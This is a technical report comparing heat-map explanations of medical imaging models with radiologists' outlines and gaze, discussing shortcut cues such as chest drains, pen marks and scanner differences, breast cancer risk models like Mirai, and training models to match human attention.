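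In the early 2020s, a Stanford team of engineers and radiologists tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, in one of the largest comparisons of this kind. The methods were applied to convolutional networks trained to recognise ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images, and three others did so independently to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was 24 per cent lower than the other three radiologists' overlap, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29 per cent lower. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as you'd expect from its coarse grid.

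The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices well, with an AUC of 0.97, but its heat maps had an average overlap of only 0.16 with the devices' outlines. A thin tube fills very little of a wide Grad-CAM cell, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the network was responding to something else.

The choice of score also affected whether the maps or the radiologists did better. On consolidation, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than double the radiologists', but Grad-CAM did not do significantly better than them in the pointing game on any finding. Radiologists often disagree about where consolidation ends, which may help explain their low overlap.

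The Stanford team pointed out that a poor score has at least two possible causes. The model may have used the wrong evidence, or the heat-map method may have misrepresented a model that used the right evidence. The score doesn't show which happened, so a hospital that rejected models with poor scores might reject a sound one. The clip example shows that a good score is just as ambiguous.

### Heat maps compared with gaze

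In another early comparison, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used 91 chest X-rays that all five REFLACX radiologists had read. They compared the average gaze of four radiologists with each heat map, the fifth radiologist's gaze, and a plain outline of the lungs and the space between them. One of their two networks had attention gates, which multiply its feature maps by a learned mask.

The second column of the table corrects for radiologists looking at much the same parts of every chest. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues averaged the gaze over all the X-rays and fitted this average to each patient's chest. They then took the heat map's correlation with the gaze on that patient's X-ray and subtracted its correlation with the fitted average.

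| Compared with the gaze of four radiologists | Correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze of the fifth radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

Before the correction, the lung outline matched the radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did, although the outline contained no information about disease. A heat map could therefore get a high correlation just by covering the lungs.

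After the correction, the network with attention gates matched a radiologist's score. The paper takes this as a sign that heat maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. But both scores are close to zero, so the result mainly reflects how little the radiologists' gazes had in common beyond their shared habits. On a corrected version of AUC, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the heat map 0.529.

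The Grad-CAM maps in the table combine the maps for all 14 labels the network could give, including those it judged absent. For the ordinary network, this full combination had a correlation of 0.437, compared with 0.252 for a map that combined only the findings the network reported. This may be because radiologists also look for diseases that they end up ruling out. A map that explains only the model's diagnosis could therefore score lower because it leaves out the areas they checked for other diseases.

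### Three architectures compared with gaze in 2026

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of network with human gaze. ResNet-50 is convolutional, ViT-Base is a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba processes image patches as a sequence while updating a running summary. The chest X-rays and gaze data came from Karargyris's dataset, so the human standard was one radiologist's gaze. The networks were trained without the gaze data to label each X-ray as normal, pneumonia or heart failure.

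Alongside correlation, the team used Jensen-Shannon similarity. They scaled the heat map and the gaze map so that each added up to 1, giving two distributions, *P* and *Q*. With *M* as the average of the two, the similarity is:

1 − ½ Σ*P*(*x*) log₂[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] − ½ Σ*Q*(*x*) log₂[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)]

It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no area in common. The table shows the results on the 107 test images. "Frozen" means the team kept most of the transformer as it was after training on ordinary photographs.

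| Network and heat-map method | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| ViT-Base, relevance propagation | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ViT-Base frozen, relevance propagation | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

Vision Mamba had the highest similarity but a correlation of about zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that its map marked the right places but gave them the wrong weights. The eight-patch example suggests another explanation: when gaze is spread over much of the image, a high similarity may mean only that the heat is spread out too. Suppose the gaze map has three times as much weight in the lesion patch as in each of the others. A flat heat map would have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.97 to it. A heat map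 that tripled the wrong patch would still reach 0.92, with a correlation of −0.14.

The choice of score also changes the conclusion about the two versions of ViT-Base. The frozen version was less accurate, but it was closer to the radiologist's gaze when measured by Jensen-Shannon similarity. The team presents this as evidence that matching gaze and classifying well are separate goals. When measured by correlation, however, the more accurate version was closer to the gaze.

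Changing only the heat-map method, from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM, raised ResNet-50's correlation from 0.15 to 0.35. Score-CAM weights each feature map by running the network on a masked copy of the image instead of using gradients. The transformer and Vision Mamba used another type of method, relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer. The differences between architectures in the table could therefore be partly due to the different methods. Stefani and colleagues also caution that resembling a human does not make a network better.

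Current text-generating models have not matched radiologists closely either. *CheXthought* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' visual attention on 300 chest X-rays. Before any training on gaze, agreement was only modestly positive for findings such as an enlarged heart, pneumonia and oedema.

### Correct answers from places people did not look

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) tests a heat-map method of the same name on a model that answers questions about everyday photographs. The method combines attention weights and gradients over every word of the model's answer. Shen compared its maps with maps of where people directed their attention when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.25 for GLIMPSE, 0.02 for Grad-CAM and 0.015 for raw attention weights. All three methods were applied to the same model, so someone who used only Grad-CAM might have concluded that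 the model's evidence had almost nothing in common with people's.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from questions that the model answered correctly. One question was what type of tennis court a photograph showed. People attended to the player, while the heat map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, and the model answered "clay". Another was whether the people in a boat were going forward or backward. People attended to the body of the boat, while the heat map highlighted the oars and the splashing water. Both maps would have lost points on an overlap test, although the surface of a court is better evidence of its type than the player.

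Shen chose the two photographs as illustrations, so they do not show how often a model finds good evidence that people overlook. Across the whole dataset, hiding the places people attended to lowered the model's confidence slightly more than hiding the places GLIMPSE ranked highest. This suggests that the model usually relied on much the same parts of the image as people did.

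## Useful signals and shortcuts outside the marked region

A heat map can highlight areas outside the expert's marked region because the model is using a real sign of disease or because it is using a shortcut, and the map can look identical in both cases. Most of the evidence that both happen comes from other kinds of experiment.

### Whether a first impression adds to a careful reading

Information that radiologists pick up from tissue away from a tumour is useful only if it adds something to a search for lesions. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does, first with radiologists and then with a model.

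In the first experiment, 19 radiologists judged 60 cases twice. Of the 60 cases, 19 had cancer. The radiologists first saw each image for half a second and rated how abnormal it looked from 0 to 100. Later they read the same cases in the ordinary way, without knowing they had seen them before, and rated them from 1 to 5. The cancers were hard to find. In each cancer case, one of the two radiologists who originally screened the woman had missed the cancer.

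The average AUC was 0.77 for the glimpse and 0.90 for the full reading. Among the cancer cases, the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.01. Multiplying each radiologist's two ratings together raised the AUC by an average of 3 per cent over the full reading alone, and lowered it for only two of the 19 radiologists.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence of separate information than it seems, because half-second ratings are noisy and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Noise can't explain why the combined ratings did better, but the rating scales might explain part of it. The five-point scale in the ordinary reading gives many cases the same score, and the 100-point first impression breaks those ties. A finer scale in the ordinary reading might have given radiologists some of the same benefit.

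First impressions may also cause false alarms. Among the normal cases, a first-impression score 50 points higher was associated with a full-reading score about 0.85 points higher.

In the second experiment, 53 radiologists gave first impressions of 80 cases, 20 of them with cancer. The team trained a simple classifier to combine these impressions with the score from a model that scans a mammogram patch by patch for masses and calcifications. They trained the classifier on 79 cases at a time and tested it on the one left out.

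| Evidence | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average first impression of 53 radiologists | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Model | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.94 |

Reaching an AUC of 0.88 required averaging the first impressions of 53 radiologists. A single radiologist's first impressions raised the model's AUC by about 3 per cent on average, with an improvement for 34 of the 53. They helped for every radiologist whose own AUC after a glimpse was at least 0.635, roughly the level needed to be confident of beating chance with this many images.

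The radiologists evidently picked up something that the model missed, but it could have come from the tumour itself. All 20 cancer cases contained a tumour, and some radiologists may have glimpsed one that the model had scored too low.

### Whole-breast texture and first impressions

If first impressions depend on the texture of the whole breast, software should be able to predict them from measurements of that texture. To collect first impressions, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (*Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, 2023) asked 13 readers to rate 4,191 images of single breasts after seeing each one for half a second. Earlier experiments had identified these readers as unusually good at such judgements. The team averaged the ratings for each image and kept the images in the highest and lowest quarters, 1,048 in each.

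Software then calculated 130 numbers for each image. Twenty describe the spread of brightness across the breast, such as its range and standard deviation. The other 110 describe how the brightness of each pixel relates to that of nearby pixels. A classifier using these numbers separated high-rated from low-rated images with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC was 0.82 for images of healthy women and 0.83 for images taken two years before a diagnosis, with no visible sign of cancer. It was lowest, at 0.69, for images with a visible cancer. The paper suggests that too few of those had low ratings for the classifier to learn from. The readers may also have responded to the tumour itself, which measurements of the whole breast describe poorly.

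These figures measure how well texture predicts the readers' ratings, not how well it predicts cancer. They also leave out the middle half of the images. The ratings were a poor guide to cancers that were not yet visible. About 12.2 per cent of the images with no visible sign two years before diagnosis fell in the top quarter of ratings, compared with 11.5 per cent of normal images. For visible cancers, the share was 59 per cent.

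Several of the most useful measurements have no specific location in the image. For example, the standard deviation of brightness would stay the same if you shuffled every pixel in the breast. A heat map could attribute part of the model's prediction to each pixel, but an outline would have to cover the whole breast to contain the evidence.

### Predicting cancer before there is a lesion

Researchers can also skip the radiologists' impressions and train a model on later diagnoses. The best-known example is Mirai, a 2021 model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years. Its developers trained it on 210,819 screening exams from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*. One network extracts features from each of the four standard views,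 and a second stage combines them. The last stage adds a non-negative amount for each further year, so the five-year risk cannot be lower than the four-year risk.

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives Mirai's concordance index as 0.76 to 0.81 on tests in the US, Sweden and Taiwan. This index resembles an AUC but accounts for timing by measuring how often the woman diagnosed sooner had the higher score.

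If a cancer appears four years after a mammogram, the original image may have shown nothing for experts to outline. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* notes that a model predicting such a cancer may use features spread through the tissue that precede any visible finding. An overlap test then has no marked region to compare with the heat map. If researchers use the site of the later tumour instead, they assume that the early evidence was in the same place.

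### Mirai and the difference between the breasts

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, used artificial images to discover that Mirai responds partly to differences between the breasts. Mirai needs views of both breasts, but some public datasets contain only one. When the team supplied a mirror image as the missing breast, Mirai rated every case low risk. They then mirrored one breast in complete examinations, and the scores stayed low even when that breast contained a lesion that needed follow-up. Mirroring had copied the lesion to both sides, so the breasts no longer differed.

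No real patient has perfectly matching breasts, so Mirai might behave oddly on such images. The team therefore also built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first network but then only compares left with right. It divides each view into overlapping windows, each covering a twenty-fifth of the view, and calculates the difference *D* between the features of the two breasts in each window *w*. The score is the average of the largest difference in the view from above and the largest in the angled view:

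score = ½ [max *D*(*w*, above) + max *D*(*w*, angled)]

| Time until diagnosis | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Within 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so the scores of one account for roughly half the variation in the other. Left-right differences are evidently a large part of what Mirai uses, but not all of it. Measuring those differences requires the healthy breast as much as the other one.

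The same cue can also mislead. In one healthy woman with two implants, one view of the right breast left out the implant, and the resulting difference led AsymMirai to give her a moderate cancer risk score. Mirai correctly gave her a low score. In another healthy woman, a badly positioned breast led AsymMirai to give a high score, and Mirai also ranked her risk above that of 84 per cent of patients. Even an accurate heat map of the difference between the breasts would not show whether it came from the tissue or from how a technician had positioned the woman.

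Some evidence comes from comparing examinations over time. Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025), in *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, studied 206,929 women in British Columbia and found that a model predicted cancer better with earlier mammograms than with one examination alone. *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history* describes another model, which uses changes between examinations along with traditional risk factors. It predicted cancer over ten years with an AUC of 0.80. If tissue looks normal now but looked different three years ago, an outline on the current image does not show the earlier appearance.

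### How good the current risk models are

In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested Mirai and three other models on 112,621 mammograms that British radiologists had read as negative. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women developed breast cancer. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. Under agreements with the companies, the paper does not report which model had which AUC.

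The 4 per cent of women whom the best model scored highest included about 20 per cent of those who later developed cancer. A little over 5 per cent of these high-scoring women developed it, compared with 1.1 per cent of all the women. So the scores identify a group at clearly higher risk, but most women in it do not develop cancer.

Some of the signal may come from tumours that radiologists overlooked. The best model's AUC was 0.77 for interval cancers and 0.69 for cancers found at the next round or later. Rothwell and colleagues suggest that the models partly detect subtle signs of existing disease. If so, some of the heat outside the marked region falls on lesions that nobody marked.

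*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, September 2026) separates the two kinds of signal a little better. It used Swedish mammograms that radiologists had read as negative to test two models designed to find lesions and two designed to predict risk. The table shows their AUCs.

| Model | Purpose | Interval cancers, within 2 years | Later cancers, up to 7 years |
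|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA Detection | Finding lesions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Transpara Detection | Finding lesions | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Mirai | Predicting risk | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Transpara Risk | Predicting risk | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Transpara Risk combines the lesion score from Transpara Detection with breast density and a breast texture score. It outperformed Transpara Detection, which suggests that density and texture add information to a search for lesions. Density alone had an AUC of 0.64 for interval cancers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from texture, and some of it may have come from how the company trained the risk model.

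Regulators have begun to authorise software that predicts risk from the image alone. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), allowed Clairity to sell Allix5, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. Radiologists should consider the score only after interpreting the image. The FDA's order requires manufacturers of such software to show that its predictions remain accurate across sites, patient groups and imaging systems, but not to show which part of an image produced a score. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, the FDA has since cleared DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, reportedly the first such product that also works with 3D mammograms.

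Even a dependable prediction may not be useful. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who objects that nobody yet knows whether more accurate risk scores improve patients' health.

### Chest drains, hospital markings and pen marks

Models can also score well by using features that aren't signs of the disease. In 2020 a team led by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined a model that detected pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air escaping into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and about 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

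Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the lower figure is closer to how well the model would work for patients who still need a diagnosis. The model's use of drains as a shortcut may not explain the whole gap, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see.

Models for detecting COVID-19 are a more extreme example. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one set of hospitals and those of other patients from elsewhere. A model could then separate the two groups by anything that differed between the hospitals. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained models on such data. The models' AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources but fell below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The heat maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also lettering and markers near the edges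 of the X-rays.

Here the heat maps pointed to a shortcut, because a letter at the edge of an X-ray cannot be a sign of pneumonia. When the heat falls on normal-looking tissue, a reader can't tell from the map alone whether the model is using a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

Photographs of moles allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add the suspected cue to the same mole. Dermatologists often mark the skin with a purple pen before removing a suspicious mole. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial skin-cancer model on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without pen marks.

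| Image | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Without pen marks | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With pen marks | 100% | 45.8% |
| With pen marks cropped out | 100% | 97.2% |

The pen marks raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107. The moles were the same in both conditions, so the marks must have caused the increase. Rulers can have a similar effect. A Stanford team reported in 2018 that its skin-cancer model was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, probably because doctors tend to measure lesions that worry them.

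### Cues without a location

Cropping removes a pen mark, but some shortcuts are present throughout the image. Scanners differ in contrast, noise and processing, so an X-ray can reveal where it was taken even without lettering.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34 per cent of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. Another network could tell the hospitals apart more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking every image from the first hospital above every image from the second would give an AUC of 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.93 at those two hospitals but 0.82 at a third.

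Risk models may have a related weakness. In the British comparison, one of the four models had an AUC of 0.62 on images from Philips machines and about 0.68 on those from GE machines. The machines were at different sites, so the women may also have differed, but the other three models showed no reliable difference between the two groups, which makes the machines a more likely explanation. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a concordance index of 0.63 for Mexican women on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

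A lower score on a new scanner doesn't prove that a model used the scanner as a shortcut, because the model may have learned real signs of disease that look different in the new images. In either case, a heat map could highlight the right tissue without showing that the model would do worse on a new scanner.

Models can also predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. In 2022 a team led by the radiologist Judy Gichoya trained networks that did this with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays. The networks still did well after the team heavily blurred the images or removed the coarse pattern, and no single part of the body accounted for the result. Some of the information may come from the equipment. William Lotter found in 2024 that how hospitals take and process X-rays affects what a model infers about race.

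A diagnostic model may be able to infer race without using it. Race becomes a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data, for instance because doctors diagnosed a disease less often in one group. In a 2025 study of chest X-ray models trained on images and text, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that the models missed disease in Black patients and women more often than radiologists did, and that their internal representations contained a lot of demographic information. These findings are consistent with a shortcut but do not establish one. Donnelly and colleagues report that Mirai also does worse for African American women, with a three-year AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.77 for white women. They note that few of the patients in Mirai's training data were African American.

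Weak traces of this kind can even support absurd predictions. In December 2024, researchers at Dartmouth reported that a network could predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (AUC 0.73). A knee doesn't show what someone eats, but the network could have combined traces of the clinic, the equipment and the patient's sex and race.

### Shortcuts inside the marked region

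A chest drain, like the metal clip in the worked example, can lie inside the region the expert marked, because it passes through the chest wall into the space where air has collected. A model that had learned to detect drains could therefore pass an overlap test on patients whose condition doctors had already treated.

The table gives a real case of each combination. It leaves out cues such as scanner style, which are neither inside nor outside a region. Models in the top row pass an overlap test and models in the bottom row fail it, but a hospital needs models from the left column. To tell which column a model belongs in, researchers have to change the cue or test the model where the cue no longer predicts the disease.

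| | Dependable sign | Undependable cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the marked region** | A visible tumour: in the study by Koch and colleagues, the system's marks fell on all 126 cancers that radiologists had found at screening | A chest drain inside a pneumothorax: the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without |
| **Outside the marked region** | The healthy breast, as half of a left-right comparison: Donnelly and colleagues predicted cancer within a year from such differences with an AUC of 0.79 | Lettering at the edge of a COVID-19 X-ray: the AUC fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8 at other hospitals |

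## What happens when models are trained to match people

Developers can try to train a model not to rely on shortcuts such as chest drains and pen marks. They often have outlines or gaze recordings that show where experts think the disease is, so they can reward the model for heat maps that agree, a method called explanation supervision. They hope that a model that learns to highlight the right place will stop using cues elsewhere.

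### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its prediction loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Explanation supervision adds a penalty for disagreeing with a person. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form, which in this report's symbols is:

total loss = *L*(prediction, label) + λ × *D*(*H*, *R*)

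*H* is the model's heat map, *R* is the expert's region or gaze map, and *D* measures how much they disagree. The number λ sets how much that disagreement counts. The model needs *R* only during training.

Dembinsky and colleagues use two versions of *D*. One is the share of the heat that falls outside *R*. The other is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two maps, so *D* is 0 when the maps have the same pattern.

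In the earlier example with eight patches, the heat map that tripled the lesion patch had 70 per cent of its heat outside the lesion, so the first version of *D* is 0.70 and the second is 0.25. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 80 per cent, its prediction loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. With the first penalty and a λ of 0.5, the total loss is 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. Training could cut the total to 0.22 by moving all the heat into the lesion patch, without improving the prediction.

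Training a model to match where experts look can change its heat map without changing the evidence it uses, because networks that use different evidence can have the same heat map. For instance, training may penalize input gradients outside the region experts marked, but those gradients are zero when the model's score has reached its cap. If a chest drain outside the region helped push the score to the cap, the penalty there can be zero even though the model relies on the drain.

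Developers can also use the expert's region to change the input. In foreground-only training, the model has to classify a second copy of each image, in which plain background replaces everything outside the object:

total loss = *L*(prediction from full image, label) + λ × *L*(prediction from object alone, label)

This formula contains no heat map. Background cues can't help the model with the second copy, so it has to learn something from the object. It may still use those cues when it sees the full image.

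### A warning from chest X-rays

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether models predict better when their saliency maps highlight the right regions. The first experiment used artificial images in which a network had to tell one cross from two. In the training images, a small box in one bottom corner always gave away the answer, and in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got every test image wrong, with an AUC of 0.

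Penalizing heat outside the crosses prevented this, and across all the networks, those with better overlap tended to be more accurate. The one exception was a network trained on images with scrambled backgrounds, which learned to count crosses even though its heat map still highlighted the box.

The team then used real X-rays. In one task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart. Ninety per cent of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital's collection and 10 per cent from another's, and the test data reversed these proportions. In the other task, networks had to recognise pneumonia, which was linked to the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient. A network that relied on the hospital or the direction instead of the disease would do badly on the test.

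The table shows the results. Overlap is between the heat map, made from input gradients, and the region the network was supposed to use.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the region (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| An older gradient penalty (Right for the Right Reasons) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
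| Pixels outside the region scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalty for representing full and scrambled images differently (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network tries to tell full from scrambled images (Adversarial) | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Several methods helped, but the models whose heatmaps overlapped most with the regions experts marked did not make the best predictions. For pneumonia, GradMask had the highest overlap but an AUC no better than chance, while ActDiff had the highest AUC and slightly less overlap than the ordinary network. For enlarged hearts, GradMask and ActDiff raised both overlap and AUC. Scrambling the pixels raised AUC further on that task, with slightly less overlap than ordinary training, though its results varied a lot between training runs.

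Without the misleading link, the methods mostly left performance about the same or made it worse. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. GradMask scored 0.94 and 0.75, and ActDiff only 0.63 and 0.60.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of an image. A box in the corner is, but X-rays from two hospitals can differ everywhere, including in the heart. A network can also learn a pattern inside the region experts marked and then respond to the same pattern outside it.

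The experiment is a limited test of matching experts. For enlarged hearts, the region was a circle that cut off the edges of the X-ray, not an outline drawn by a radiologist. The data sets were small and the shifts extreme. The team also tuned each method on images with the same reversed link as the test images, which a hospital could not do for a shift it had not encountered.

### Penalising the heat map or changing the input

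Dembinsky and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. Each set of images had one shortcut, which was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct answer 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the time. In the most important test, the shortcut was random.

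Penalties on the heat map raised the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Foreground-only training raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but affected the heat maps less. The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team chose each λ by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test.

The team also tested the trained networks on images containing only the clothing or only the shortcut. After foreground-only training, the networks depended more on the clothing, most clearly when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly linked background. The tint was harder to remove because cutting out the background left it on the clothing. Scanner style would cause the same problem in an X-ray.

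Comparing six heat-map methods also suggests that the penalties changed the maps more than the networks. The team penalised only input gradients during training. The improvement carried over to two closely related methods, but was weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. If the networks had switched to relying on the clothing, you'd expect all six methods to show it.

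The networks' behaviour could also improve while the maps became less faithful. When the background matched the label 95 per cent of the time, foreground-only training made a network more accurate and more dependent on the clothing, but all six kinds of heat map scored worse for faithfulness. A map that highlights a shortcut can be perfectly faithful if the network uses that shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. A heatmap that highlights an object may be weak evidence that an ordinary network uses the object, and it is even weaker evidence if training directly rewarded the network for highlighting it.

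Foreground-only training also suits the clothing images, whose outlines contain all the relevant evidence by design, but it may not suit medical images. On a mammogram, blanking out everything except the tumour would remove the tissue in which radiologists detected abnormality without a lesion. It would also remove the opposite breast, so the model could not compare left and right. Penalising heat outside the outline has the same drawback, because it discourages a model from using real evidence that the expert did not mark.

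### Human gaze as a script or a guide

Gaze gives a model more to imitate than an outline does, because it includes the search as well as the result. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials of answering questions about charts, counting objects or searching crowded pictures. They then used the recordings to train a model that gives written answers to questions about images.

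The team trained the model on written examples of reasoning instead of penalising a heat map. A larger model received an image, a question and usually a list of the places where a person's eyes had stopped. It wrote a solution in which every step referred to a point in the image. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition, and trained the smaller model to produce the remaining solutions from the image and question alone.

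The versions differed in how strictly the written steps had to follow the person's gaze. In the strictest, every fixation needed its own step. In another, the larger model could choose among the fixations but not add other places. In the loosest, it could both leave out fixations and add other places. Another version used no gaze data, and one used fixations from a different trial. A further version skipped the larger model and combined the fixations with what people had said while thinking aloud.

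To measure alignment, the team turned the points in the model's answer into a probability map and calculated how well it predicted where people had looked:

alignment = average of log₂[*p*(fixation, from model's points) / *p*(fixation, if all places were equally likely)]

A score of 0 bits means the model's points don't help predict human fixations, and a score of 1 bit means they double the predicted probability of the fixated places, on a geometric average. Human fixations scored 1.97 bits at predicting other human fixations.

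After the first stage of training, the team used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model almost entirely for correct answers, with no reward for matching gaze. The table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, and alignment in bits per fixation.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
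| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Gaze from a different trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gaze with thinking aloud | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A selection of the fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

The original model was already 55.5 per cent accurate, so forcing it to take a step for every fixation taught it almost nothing about answering questions. Training on real gaze made the model no more accurate than training on gaze from a different trial, although it brought the model's attention much closer to people's. The model learned where people look but not how to use that information. Sarch and colleagues found that it tended to re-examine the same places and often became confused or got stuck in loops.

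People sometimes look at things for reasons that don't apply to a model. They may look back at a chart's legend because they have forgotten what a colour means, whereas the model still has the whole image available. A model trained on a script that includes every such look learns to work around a human limitation.

Gaze as a loose guide did better, but most of the improvement came from the written reasoning. The reasoning examples alone raised accuracy by 8.7 points over the original model, and adding gaze as a guide raised it by another 1.1. The team repeated the tests but not the training when estimating uncertainty, so part of that 1.1 could be luck in training. They also didn't test a loose guide made from shuffled gaze, which would show whether the right fixations mattered.

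Reinforcement learning removed the difference in accuracy, leaving both versions at 68.8 per cent. It also raised the no-gaze model's alignment with human gaze from 0.71 to 0.99, without rewarding the model for looking where people look. Some similarity to human gaze evidently comes from getting better at the task.

After reinforcement learning, the one advantage the gaze-guided version kept was that it cited more accurate points in the image. Of the points it cited, 84.1 per cent were on or near what the reasoning step described, compared with 79.8 per cent for the no-gaze version. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the points, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it 87 to 90 per cent of the time. Better citations make an answer easier for a person to check, but they do not show which parts of the image the model used internally, because they are part of its output.

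### Moving attention while keeping the answers

A vision transformer can also learn to match human gaze without losing accuracy. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained the attention weights of Google's ViT-B/16 on maps of where people looked in 10,000 everyday photographs. The maps came from mouse movements, a substitute for eye tracking. A control version was trained on the same maps paired with the wrong photographs.

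The version with the correct maps resembled human attention more closely than the control or the original on all five measures. The comparison with the shuffled control shows that the model learned something about where people look in particular images, not only that they tend to look at the middle. Its accuracy at naming objects barely changed on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, or ones taken from unusual angles.

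"No cost" also meant no gain in accuracy, and the training objective helps explain why. It had two parts:

total loss = change in the model's final summary of the image + λ × mismatch between its attention map and the human map

The first part rewarded the model for preserving the summary that its final stage uses to name the object. Knights also kept that final stage fixed. The training therefore rewarded the model for changing its attention maps without changing its answers, and its success is good evidence that this is possible.

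Knights argues that the model learned to do more than copy the human attention maps. The original model gave slightly more attention to large objects than small ones, while people do the opposite. Training reversed the model's preference, even though size was not part of the objective. But the human maps already showed more attention to small objects, so a model that only copied them would acquire the same preference.

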